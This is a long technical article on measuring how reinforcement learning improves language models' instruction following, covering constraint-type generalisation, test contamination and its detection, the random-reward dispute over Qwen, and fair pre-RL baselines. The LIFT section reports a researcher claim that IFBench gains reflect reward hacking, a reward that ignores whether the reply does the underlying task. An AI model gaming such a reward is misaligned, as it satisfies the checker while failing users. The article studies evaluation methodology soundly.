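A 7-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, scored 85.2% on IFEval's constraints in multi-turn form after training only on single-turn prompts, compared with 90.2% after training on multi-turn prompts. On IFBench's constraints, the single-turn model was slightly ahead, at 71.7% to 68.6%. Training on single-turn prompts therefore worked nearly as well as training on multi-turn prompts, though comparing two trained models doesn't show how much either gained over the pre-RL model.

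#### Parameter values

Most constraints contain a number or word that developers can vary. Pyatkin and colleagues trained three versions of a model on the same constraints with different ranges of values: the test's own range, a wider range that included it, and a range that didn't overlap with it. For "at most N sentences", for example, the non-overlapping version trained on values from 20 to 40 and was tested on values from 1 to 20.

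The model trained on a range that didn't overlap with the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval than the other two. The model trained on a wider range did about as well as the one trained on the test's own range, and often better. So some of what a model learns is tied to the specific amounts in its training data, and training on more varied amounts helps.

Part of the shortfall in the sentence example may have occurred because the training limits were too easy, not because small limits were new. Many replies have fewer than 20 sentences, so a limit of 30 is easy to meet by accident. If every sampled reply passes, the model learns nothing from the prompt, just as when every reply fails. Reversing the experiment by training on limits of 1 to 20 and testing on 20 to 40 wouldn't settle this, because the test limits would then be the easy ones. Developers could instead choose two ranges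 that are equally hard for the pre-RL model.

#### Combinations

Pyatkin and colleagues also found that training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

A harder question is whether training on simple requests prepares a model for complex ones. The best-controlled evidence comes from image generation, so it is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about text models. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) compares a model trained only on easy scenes with one trained on the benchmark's full range of difficulty. On scenes more complex than any it had trained on, the easy-trained model achieved 79% of the fully trained model's improvement over the untrained model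 in getting individual object counts right, but only 55% in getting every count in a scene right. For spatial relations, the corresponding figures were 64% and 46%.

Simple arithmetic may explain part of that difference. A model that gets each of six counts right 90% of the time, independently, gets all six right only 53% of the time, so a small error rate on single demands becomes a large one on combinations. Developers should therefore report both the average pass rate per demand and the share of requests on which every demand passes. Chang and colleagues trained on single requests and also tried pairs, which allows a small test of the same kind in text.

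### IFBench: unseen constraint types

IFBench is the most developed test of whether RL gains extend to new types of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues released it in July 2025 with 58 test constraints and a separate list of 29 training constraints, called IFTrain. They collected some constraints by asking language model users which ones they had tried, and wrote others to cover core skills.

They then attached the test constraints to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using only conversations left out of its public release. Human annotators checked that each constraint fit its prompt, since a constraint about code, for example, doesn't fit a request for a summary. The resulting test set has 300 prompts, and both the base prompt and the constraint type are new in each.

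IFBench tests new types of constraints but not entirely new categories. Its test constraints cover areas such as counting, formatting and copying from the input, and Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training constraints to exercise these three skills too. A gain on IFBench therefore belongs in the table's fifth row, not its last. The score measures only compliance with the constraints, and Yoon and colleagues find that models with higher compliance on IFBench tend to write worse answers.

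#### Adding familiar constraints

To test how much familiarity matters, Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's constraints. IFEval scores were highest with all 25. IFBench scores depended much less on how many IFEval constraints the training included.

In any training run, if adding a test's own constraint types to the training data raises the score on that test but barely changes the score on an unseen test, part of the score on the first test reflects practice on those types.

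#### Leaving out a category

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested the case in the last row of the table by removing one category of constraint from training at a time and evaluating on IFEval. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the score most. Removing constraints on upper and lower case, or on detectable format (such as a required number of highlighted sections), left the overall score almost unchanged at 89.65%.

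The pre-RL model already passed 94.2% of the detectable-format constraints, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints. It had little left to learn about format, so leaving format out of training could hardly have done much harm. The results therefore don't establish that formatting skills transfer from other training while length control doesn't. The overall IFEval score also dilutes the effect of omitting a category, because most of its prompts test other categories. The relevant measure is the gain on the omitted category alone, compared with the gain on that category when training includes it.

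Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) come closer to this in *VERIF* by reporting gains per category. They trained on five kinds of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style) and tested on IFEval. Most categories improved clearly, including some outside the five, but the trained categories improved more. Constraints on how a reply starts or ends showed no clear gain, and neither did constraints on which language to use, where the model already scored 100%.

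### Points gained and errors removed

The main IFBench experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through supervised and preference training. After RL, its scores rose on both the familiar test and the unseen one.

| Test | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Odds of passing multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (familiar types) | 81.1% | 92.2% | 11.1 | 59% | 2.8 |
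| IFBench (unseen types) | 25.5% | 44.6% | 19.1 | 26% | 2.4 |

In raw points, the gain on unseen constraints is much larger than the gain on familiar ones, as if the model had learned more about what it hadn't practised than about what it had. The trouble is that a model at 81.1% can gain at most 18.9 points. The share of errors removed takes this limit into account:

$$\frac{s_{\text{post}} - s_{\text{pre}}}{1 - s_{\text{pre}}}$$

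On this scale, the gain on the familiar test is much larger, but neither scale is neutral. A test near its ceiling may consist largely of easy items, and removing 59% of its errors could take less skill than removing 26% from a hard test. If some items are broken or impossible, the last errors can't be removed at all. Comparing the odds of passing (passes divided by failures) is a compromise that puts the two gains fairly close together, with the familiar test slightly ahead. A gain of "19 points" means very little on its own, so developers should always publish the scores before and after training to let readers compute whichever measure they prefer.

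Both gains must also be measured from the same checkpoint. In the introduction to their paper, Pyatkin and colleagues give the IFBench gain as 28.9 to 45.9. But 28.9 is the score of the finished Tülu 3 model, which had already been through an RL stage, and their run started from the checkpoint before that stage. The 45.9 appears elsewhere in the paper as the score of a Qwen model. The table above compares the right pair of models. Another of the paper's tables gives the starting score as 25.2, which is trivially different from the one above.

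An average over 58 constraint types can also hide large differences between them. On IFBench's constraints about words, the pass rate rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, but on counting it rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. The average gain would badly mislead a team that cares about counting. Because its 300 prompts include only a handful for each type, IFBench provides some evidence about categories but very little about single constraints.

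### How far an unseen-type gain extends

IFBench's constraints are new to the model but resemble the training constraints in form. Both are short demands that a program can check and that apply to the whole reply. Research from 2026 suggests this resemblance matters a good deal.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark whose prompts ask for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. The prompts attach constraints to individual sections, such as "this section should be in German". They also include requirements for what a section must discuss, which a model judge scores. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RL on IFTrain and, separately, on training data from their own generator. They also tested both versions on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two instruction-following benchmarks from other groups.

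| Test | Change after training on IFTrain | Change after training on LIFT's data |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

The 16-point gain on IFBench almost disappears on the other benchmarks. Goldstein and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, because IFTrain's reward doesn't measure whether the reply does the underlying task. But their own training data barely helped outside LIFT-Bench either, although its reward does measure this. A simpler explanation for both columns is that each model mostly improved on requests like those it trained on. The 39.9-point gain on LIFT-Bench belongs near the bottom of the ladder, because the same generator produced the training and test tasks, and the same scoring function served as reward and metric. The changes of a point or so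 on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench could be noise.

Wider transfer seems possible. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 900 examples with detailed scoring criteria written by experts. The share of criteria the model met on held-out examples rose by 15.5 points. On MultiChallenge, an outside benchmark of longer conversations, its pass rate for remembering earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Its score on the part of AdvancedIF that tests obedience to a system prompt rose by 12.4 points. The base model differs from the one in the LIFT experiment, so the better transfer may not be due to the data. Still, the result is a good reason to include at least one benchmark built by someone else in a different format.

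A gain on unseen constraints may also have nothing to do with constraint training. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models with RL on mathematics problems alone. The models' average IFBench scores rose by 3.2 and 1.6 points, and their IFEval scores by 6.5 and 7.9. These gains are small compared with 19.1 and come from one training run per setup, but they show that RL on an unrelated task can raise an instruction-following score, perhaps because the model learns to produce tidier answers. Training a control arm on an unrelated reward would show how much of a gain occurs without constraint training.

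### When the training and test splits are too alike

Many developers use only the least demanding held-out test, in which they split one dataset at random and test on the part they held out. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such a split can reveal. Its experiments use mathematics and medical questions, so they are evidence about test design, not steerability.

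They train one model with RL on a benchmark's training split and another, the "oracle", on the test split itself. Both then take the test. If $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ are their test scores, the Oracle Performance Gap is

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

One would expect a large gap, since the oracle has practised on the very questions in the test. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, there was almost none:

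| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training split | RL on test split | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (competition problems) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with another RL algorithm, a Llama model and three further sets of reasoning questions. They conclude that holding out questions is no longer enough to measure generalisation, because the training and test splits are so similar that training on the test questions hardly matters.

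The same numbers also have a more favourable reading. If a model that never saw the test does as well as one that trained on it, RL has generalised perfectly within that distribution of questions, and the split shows that the gain isn't memorisation. The gap between the two models' scores can't distinguish between these readings, because it is zero in both cases.

The oracle may also be weak. RL with a right-or-wrong reward never shows the model a written solution, so it is a poor way to memorise answers. On MATH, five passes through the test questions raised the score only from 68.8% to 74.0%, whereas a model that had memorised the answers would score close to 100%. A small gap may therefore reflect how RL learns more than how similar the splits are.

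To support their interpretation, Chen and colleagues repeat the experiment with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies worked examples, and find gaps of up to 36%. But the model fine-tuned this way on the MATH test scored 64.2%, below the 68.8% it scored before fine-tuning. This version of supervised training evidently damaged the model, so the contrast with RL isn't very informative. The HeadQA baselines are also doubtful because they match, to the second decimal, the scores the paper gives elsewhere for models fine-tuned on the test questions. One set is probably a copying error.

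The gap also looks small partly because of its denominator. Dividing by the oracle's whole score includes everything the model could do before training. It is more informative to ask what share of the oracle's *gain* the ordinary model achieved:

$$\frac{P_{\text{train}} - P_{\text{pre}}}{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{pre}}}$$

For the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the OPG is 1.07%, but the ordinary model achieved only 81% of the oracle's gain (4.0 points out of 5.0). GSM8K's test split is also less than a fifth the size of its training split, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on about a fifth of the training data. Chen and colleagues trained such models, and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 89.6%, compared with 91.9% for the oracle and 88.4% before RL. It achieved only about a third of the oracle's gain. On GSM8K, training on the test questions does help, but the larger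 training split makes up for it.

#### Stress tests

Chen and colleagues also test their models on questions that differ from the training data in controlled ways. In the most useful of these tests, they trained on 2,000 closely related problems and sorted the remaining problems into five groups by how far their meaning was from the training set. The gain of the 7-billion-parameter model over its untrained version fell steadily with distance:

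| Distance from training data | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The smaller model showed the same decline, from +2.25 to −3.75. Each group has only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points amounts to two problems and isn't convincing by itself, but the steady decline in both models is convincing. Developers could easily use the same design for rewriting tasks by grouping test texts by their distance from the training texts and reporting $G$ for each group.

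A test of difficulty gave less clear results. Chen and colleagues sorted problems into five levels and trained a separate model on each. The 7-billion-parameter models had nearly identical averages, between 78.6% and 80.1%. On the hardest level, the model trained on hard problems scored 64% and the one trained on easy problems scored 52%, but the first model had been trained on those same hard problems. On fresh hard problems, the two scored 52.5% and 50%. For the 3-billion-parameter models, however, the difference was larger on fresh problems than on the training ones. The fresh test was small, and the researchers also used it to choose checkpoints. Reporting results by difficulty is still good practice, since an average can hide real differences, but this experiment is weak evidence for doing so.

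The last stress test changes a rule inside the question, for instance by stating that average speed is time divided by distance. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, often because the model still applied the usual rule. This is close to a steerability test, since the model is failing to follow a rule the user has stated. But there is no pre-RL score on the altered problems, so we can't tell how RL affected this tendency, if at all.

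#### Using the oracle on a higher rung

On balance, a random split can rule out crude memorisation but is too easy to support much else. The oracle comparison is more useful on a harder split. In the LIFT experiments, Goldstein and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on documents with outlines and tested it on requests without them. It achieved 69% of the gain of a model trained on both. A model trained only on requests without outlines achieved 47% of the corresponding gain on documents with them. These figures leave plenty of room to distinguish a training method that transfers well from one that doesn't, whereas an OPG near zero would not.

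A team testing steerability could train a comparison model on new requests that use the test's constraint types but exclude the test requests themselves, with the same amount of data and number of updates as the main run. If the main run achieves nearly all of the comparison model's gain, the team should switch to a test set that differs more from the main run's training data. If it achieves only a third, most of what a model can learn by training directly on those constraint types has not transferred, even if $G$ is large in points.

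## Checking the test set for contamination

Contamination covers every route by which test items, or close copies of them, reach the model or the people tuning it. Choosing a checkpoint by its test score therefore counts, even if the model is never trained on a test item. A good split keeps the team's own test requests out of its training pool, but it can't remove test items from the starting checkpoint's earlier training data or from a dataset the team downloaded.

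### How test items leak

Contamination is hardest to prevent in pretraining, because researchers post benchmarks on public websites, often with solutions, and web crawls collect them. Instruction-tuning data, the example conversations that a model learns to imitate before RL, can also contain benchmark prompts, because teams assemble it from many older collections.

If a test prompt appears among the RL prompts, the leak affects only the post-RL model. In mathematics, a leaked question without its answer is only a partial leak. But a request for at most 100 words needs no answer key, because the verifier computes the reward from the request and the output, so the leaked prompt alone is enough to train the model on that test item.

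Synthetic training data can leak a benchmark without containing any of its test prompts, because the model still practises the kinds of demand that the benchmark tests. The data mentioned earlier, built from IFEval's own list of constraints, was for Nemotron-4 340B, a large Nvidia model. The model's technical report, which Pyatkin and colleagues cite, describes combining those constraints with synthetic instructions.

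### What a leak does to the gain

Suppose 10% of the test items leaked into the RL prompts. The pre-RL model scores 0.40 on leaked and clean items alike. The post-RL model scores 0.90 on the leaked items and 0.50 on the clean ones, so its overall score is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.54. The apparent gain is 0.14, but the gain on clean items is only 0.10. In general, if a share $f$ of the items leaked,

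$$G = g_{\text{clean}} + f\,(g_{\text{leaked}} - g_{\text{clean}})$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{leaked}}$ are the gains on each group. Here a 10% leak overstates the gain by 40%. (This takes 0.10 as the true gain, which assumes that the leaked items would have improved as much as the others without the leak.)

The jump to 0.90 may be too pessimistic for a short run. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports no significant difference between RL on contaminated prompts and RL on clean ones after a small number of training steps. Chen and colleagues similarly found that RL on the test questions themselves often added very little. Both results come from tasks with a right answer, mostly mathematics, and longer runs might give different results.

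A pretraining leak can bias $G$ in either direction. If the pre-RL model already recites what it memorised, the score on leaked items might be 0.90 both before and after RL. $G$ then falls to 0.09, which understates the true gain. But the pre-RL model may have memorised the material without reliably producing it, perhaps because it puts its answers in the wrong format. If RL fixes the format and the score on leaked items rises from 0.60 to 0.90, $G$ is 0.12, which overstates the true gain. Subtracting the pre-RL score removes only the part of the memorised advantage that shows up before RL.

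### Searching and comparing

The easiest check is to search the training data for each test item, first word for word and then by n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words (say, 13). Rewriting requests built from one template all share its wording, so the team should strip out the template and search for the source texts and the goals separately. N-gram searches still miss paraphrases and translations. They also miss shared constraint types, since "at most 8 sentences" and "don't go over 30 sentences" have no long run of words in common.

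Embedding search can find paraphrases of test items in the training data. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together, and someone then reads the training items nearest to each test item. No distance is a natural cut-off, but the team can calibrate one by planting paraphrases of some test items in a copy of the training data and measuring how far they are from the originals.

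This method works badly for constraints, because a prompt's topic tends to affect the similarity more than its constraint does. Two recipe requests with different constraints will look similar, while a recipe request and a legal memo request with the same constraint will look very different. Comparing the lists of constraint types directly works better. IFBench's 58 test constraints and 29 training constraints make 1,682 pairs, few enough for one person to check by hand.

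Both searches require the training text. A team always has its own RL prompts and should check them, but it rarely has the pretraining text for an openly released model.

If the searches turn up suspicious items, the team should compute $G$ separately for the suspect and clean items and compare those gains, not the final scores. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Given five attempts per problem, an RL-trained mathematics model called Eurus solved 10 of 30 problems from its own training data but only 1 of 30 from a 2026 competition. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had already solved 8 and 1 respectively, so most of the difference between the two sets existed before the RL run.

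Comparing the gains on suspect and "clean" items misses any leak that nobody suspected, because the leaked items are counted as clean and reduce the difference between the two gains. The comparison is also noisy when the suspect group is small. With 30 suspect items among 300, the gains would have to differ by more than about 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance.

With freshly written items, the team can avoid contamination without access to the training data. If the team writes new source texts and new constraint types after the RL prompts are final, neither checkpoint can have been trained on them. But new items may be easier or harder than old ones, so a smaller gain on them doesn't prove a leak. The pre-RL model's scores on both sets give some idea of how comparable they are. New items that reuse familiar constraint types also fail to detect contamination through synthetic data. Once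 published, new items can enter later training data. IFBench has been public since July 2025, so a model trained after that may well have been trained on its constraints.

Teams can also publish their RL prompts, as Pyatkin and colleagues did, so that outsiders can search them for test items. These searches can find leaks in the RL stage but not in pretraining or instruction tuning, and they miss any in prompts left off the published list.

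### Why likelihood-based detectors fail after RL

Outsiders without the training data have to infer leaks from the model. The usual detectors measure how probable the model finds a text, for instance through perplexity, which is low when the model predicts each word confidently. They work, when they do, because of what pretraining and supervised fine-tuning optimise. If $x_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of a training text and $R(o)$ is the reward for an output $o$, the two objectives are

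$$\text{minimise } -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{o\sim p_\theta}\big[R(o)\big]$$

The objective on the left contains the training text, so training leaves a trace by making that text more probable. The RL objective on the right contains only the model's own outputs and their rewards, so it does not directly raise the probability of a reference text. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) deliberately leaked a mathematics benchmark into an RL run and reached the same explanation. RL changed the probabilities the model assigned to the texts, but not in a way specific to the leaked ones.

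RL can hide a leak from earlier training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* describes models that saw test items during supervised fine-tuning and were then trained with GRPO. The detectors found less evidence of the leak as GRPO training continued, although the paper concludes that the models had not forgotten the leaked items. A clean result from a likelihood-based detector on a post-RL model is therefore very weak evidence that the test set didn't leak. It makes more sense to run the detector on the last checkpoint before any RL, where it can still find earlier leaks.

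### Self-Critique and LaRA

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, propose a detector called Self-Critique, which relies on a different trace. RL tends to narrow a model's outputs, and they expect the narrowing to be strongest on prompts that the model practised. The detector asks for an answer, always taking the most probable token so that chance plays no part. It then shows the model this answer and asks for a different one. At every token of both answers it computes the entropy, a measure of how undecided the model was:

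$$H_t = -\sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. This gives two sequences, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and the suspicion score is their cosine similarity, reduced if the answers differ in length:

$$\text{score} = \cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)}$$

If the cosine is 0.8 and the answers are 400 and 500 tokens long, the score is 0.64. A high score means the model's approach changed little when it was told to take a different one.

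To test the detector, Tao and colleagues deliberately leaked items into RL training sets. They added half of the problems from two mathematics competitions, 15 from each, to a set of about 46,000 prompts, and 50 logic puzzles of each of two kinds to much smaller sets. Each leaked item appeared two or three times. They then used the detector to score the leaked items and an equal number of unseen ones. They measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that a random leaked item scores higher than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5.

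LaRA instead uses the model's internal representations to check for contamination. For each test question, Gwak and colleagues generate similar questions, blank out key information in all of them, and record the model's representations at every layer. They measure how far the blanking shifts the representation, how closely the direction of the shift matches that of the similar questions, and how much the representation varies across paraphrases of the blanked question. A large shift, a closely matching direction and little variation all count as signs that the model was trained on the question. LaRA standardises the measures against items known to be clean and averages them over all layers.

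Gwak and colleagues tested three publicly available RL-trained models, using 30 problems from each model's own RL data and 30 from the 2026 competition. The table combines their AUC scores with the averages from Tao and colleagues.

| Model tested | Perplexity | Self-Critique | LaRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, planted leaks | 0.51 | 0.70 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, planted leaks | 0.53 | 0.64 | not tested |
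| Eurus, own RL data | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| LIMR, own RL data | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| OLMo, own RL data | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

LaRA does worse than both of the other detectors on Eurus, so Gwak and colleagues go too far in claiming that it consistently outperforms detectors based on outputs. Perplexity also does better on Eurus and LIMR than it should if RL leaves no likelihood trace, probably because the trained problems and the 2026 problems came from different sources, and the older ones may have been in the pretraining data. LaRA could be benefiting from the same difference. To address this, Gwak and colleagues trained further on logic puzzles, with both groups of puzzles drawn from one source. LaRA still scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on LIMR and between 0.62 and 0.72 on Eurus, so at least part of its signal seems to come from the RL training.

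The samples are small, so the scores are imprecise. Tao and colleagues had 100 items for the logic puzzles, and Self-Critique's score of 0.67 on one puzzle type has a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.76. With 60 items, Gwak and colleagues find an interval from 0.52 to 0.83 for Self-Critique on a later Eurus checkpoint. They also give two different scores for that checkpoint, 0.58 and 0.68. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) tests another detector on 300 items seen in training and 300 unseen items per model, which should make such intervals about a third as wide.

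Even if these scores are accurate, they are too low for the methods to reliably identify individual leaked items. When Gwak and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5%, Self-Critique caught 27% of the items used in training on Eurus. On a 300-item test with 30 leaks, that would flag about 8 leaked items and 13 or 14 clean ones, and miss the other 22 leaks. LaRA's best result, 52% on one of the logic-puzzle tests with LIMR, would flag about 16 leaked items and 13 or 14 clean ones.

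Leaks in pretraining also make it harder to detect leaks in RL. When Tao and colleagues leaked half of GSM8K's test set into an RL run, Self-Critique scored only 0.59, probably because the model had already seen much of GSM8K in pretraining. On the 10% of items with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure, it scored 0.88, compared with 0.54 on a random 10%.

Self-Critique needs only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step. LaRA needs the model's internal states, so it cannot be used on models available only through a company's interface.

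### The dispute over Qwen

The best-known argument about contamination in RL concerns mathematics rather than steerability. Several groups found that RL with random rewards raised Qwen2.5 models' scores on standard mathematics benchmarks, while Llama models gained little or nothing. A random reward carries no information, so it shouldn't teach the model anything, and the gain needs another explanation.

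In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute apparent gains from random rewards to test problems that leaked into pretraining data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. A Llama model completed 3.8%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a benchmark released after it. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained on those. Correct rewards produced steady gains, but random rewards did not reliably improve performance.

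They also explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. GRPO limits how far an update can usefully shift a token's probability, here to 20% in either direction. If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit takes effect, and the result is a net push upwards. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Both can be reached, so there is no consistent push. Memorised answers consist largely of high-probability tokens, so they become more frequent.

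In *Mirage or Method?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues argue instead that random rewards work when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measure this "model–task alignment" by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Their main evidence comes from puzzles about newly defined mathematical operations. Qwen2.5-7B couldn't complete any of these puzzles from a partial prompt, yet random rewards raised its score from 27.2% to 53.6%. Random rewards also raised Llama 3.1's score on the puzzles, from 60.4% to 69.2%, but lowered its score on MATH-500.

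The puzzle results are good evidence that random rewards can work without contamination, but contamination may still have played a part on MATH-500, where the signs of memorisation are strong. The completion test detects only word-for-word memory, so it can't rule out that the models had seen similar puzzles in another form.

The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence for contamination than it first seems. Qwen gets worse at arithmetic as the number of steps grows, and the small gains from random rewards faded between five-step and ten-step problems, but both explanations predict these results. The argument about probability limits doesn't favour either explanation, because it applies to any token the model is confident about, memorised or not.

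Format probably matters too. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that a reward for correct formatting alone raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 14.5 points, almost as much as random rewards did (16.7). On the operation puzzles, formatting accounted for much less, 10.0 points against 26.4.

The two groups agree that correct rewards helped on both contaminated and clean tasks, and that a gain on one familiar model and benchmark is poor evidence about RL in general.

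### What carries over to steerability tests

The leak arithmetic and the searches apply unchanged to steerability. The random-reward experiments also suggest a useful control arm. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised Qwen's score by 30.2 points and random rewards raised it by 16.7, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on the reward being right. A team measuring steerability can train a control arm with random rewards and subtract its gain. The remainder is what the content of the reward added, although a leak among the RL prompts could still inflate it.

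Memorised answers are probably a smaller problem in rewriting than in mathematics, because a rewriting request has many acceptable outputs and the web rarely contains any of them. The completion test can still show whether a model has memorised a source text or a benchmark prompt. Nobody seems to have measured whether memorising a source text makes a model easier or harder to steer.

Self-Critique and LaRA are untested on rewriting and on checkable constraints. The nearest evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who tested Self-Critique on chat models trained with human-preference methods and got scores between 0.62 and 0.70. They warn that it may behave differently on tasks with many valid solutions, and rewriting is such a task. The length factor in the score will also make length requests look more suspicious than others, because a model that obeys "use exactly 100 words" will write two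 answers of similar length whether or not it trained on the request.

Before using either detector, a team should test it on a planted leak. The team can take 200 spare requests, add half of them to the prompts of a separate RL run, and measure how well the detector distinguishes the two halves. If the AUC is close to 0.5, a clean result on the real test set is not evidence that the set is uncontaminated.

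## Comparing with the model before reinforcement learning

The gain $G$ is the score after RL minus the score before it, so a pre-RL score that is ten points too low makes the gain look ten points larger. Most possible causes of such an error are mundane, such as a mismatched prompt format or a bug in the training software.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Openly released models usually go through several training stages, and each stage leaves a checkpoint with a similar name, so it is easy to pick the wrong baseline. In the Tülu 3 run by Pyatkin and colleagues, the IFBench score rose 19.1 points from the checkpoint where the run started. The gain would have been 23.9 points if measured from the checkpoint before preference training, which scored 20.7%, and 15.7 points if measured from the released model, which had already had some RL.

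Teams that train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, can recover the pre-RL model by switching the added weights off. Chang and colleagues trained this way. Other teams need to save a copy of the model before the run starts.

A base model that has had only pretraining is an awkward baseline because it has no chat format. Pyatkin and colleagues trained three such models and left their pre-RL scores blank for this reason. After RL, the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 base models scored 54.1% and 53.7% on IFBench, well above the Tülu model's 44.6%, but without starting scores, the gain from RL is unknown. A team can get a rough starting score by showing the base model the format with a few worked examples in the prompt. The measured gain will still include learning to answer requests at all, so starting from an instruction-tuned model gives a cleaner measure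 of steerability.

### Settings to hold equal

Both checkpoints should then take the test under the same conditions.

| Setting | Rule for both checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Chat template | The same markers around the user's message |
| Prompt | The same wording, system message and examples |
| Decoding | The same temperature, top-p and repetition penalty |
| Token limit | The same limit, high enough for both models to finish |
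| Output cleaning | The same code for removing preambles and finding the answer |
| Retries | Only after technical failures |
| Refusals | The same scoring rule, fixed in advance |
| Hardware and software | The same type of machine and the same library versions |

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine mathematics models and found that temperature alone changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and top-p by up to 8. Running one model on different computer clusters changed its score on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition, by up to 8 points. Switching evaluation programs left one model at 26.6% but lowered another from 22.2% to 17.7%. Scores on a rewriting test with 1,000 requests should vary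 less, because a single AIME question is worth more than three points, but many published gains are no larger than these differences.

The effect of output cleaning is worth checking separately. Pyatkin and colleagues score each reply twice, once as written and once after removing its first or last line and some font markers. If a gain is much smaller under the looser scoring, RL has mostly taught the model to leave out openings like "Here is your summary", which is useful but only a small part of steerability.

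Retries are easy to overlook because evaluation code often handles them automatically. Chang and colleagues prompt again only after a network failure, never because a reply was poor. If the code retries bad outputs for only one model, that model is in effect scored on the better of two attempts.

Refusals can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose the pre-RL model refuses the ten hardest of 100 requests and has an average steering error of 0.20 on the rest. The post-RL model also averages 0.20 on those 90, but it attempts the hard ten and averages 0.50 on them. If the team drops refusals, the post-RL model has an average error of 0.23 and the pre-RL model 0.20, so the post-RL model looks worse because it attempted more requests. For rewriting tasks, it is fairer to treat a refusal as a copy of the source, so that its error equals the size of the requested change. Chang and colleagues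 drop refusals, along with looping and unrelated outputs, but in their main results this removed at most six outputs from any test, too few to matter.

### Each model at its best

Identical settings can still favour one model. Developers often evaluate at the temperature they used in training, and the post-RL model has had thousands of updates at that temperature. Suppose the post-RL model passes 65% of requests at temperature 1 and the pre-RL model passes 50%, a gain of 15 points. At temperature 0.3, where both models do better, they pass 66% and 58%, and the gain is 8 points. The gain is smaller because lowering the temperature improves the pre-RL model by 8 points without any training, but improves the post-RL model by only 1.

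Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then fixing them across tasks. The chat template may need to be chosen the same way, because they found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without their own template, while some raw base models may do better with none.

Developers should report both comparisons. Comparing the models at matched settings shows the effect of the new weights alone, which matters to a company that will swap one model for the other in an existing product. Comparing each model at its best settings shows whether RL achieved anything that changing the settings alone wouldn't have. Developers should choose the settings on the development set and try the same number of combinations for each model, so that neither has the advantage of more tuning.

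### Baselines that were too low

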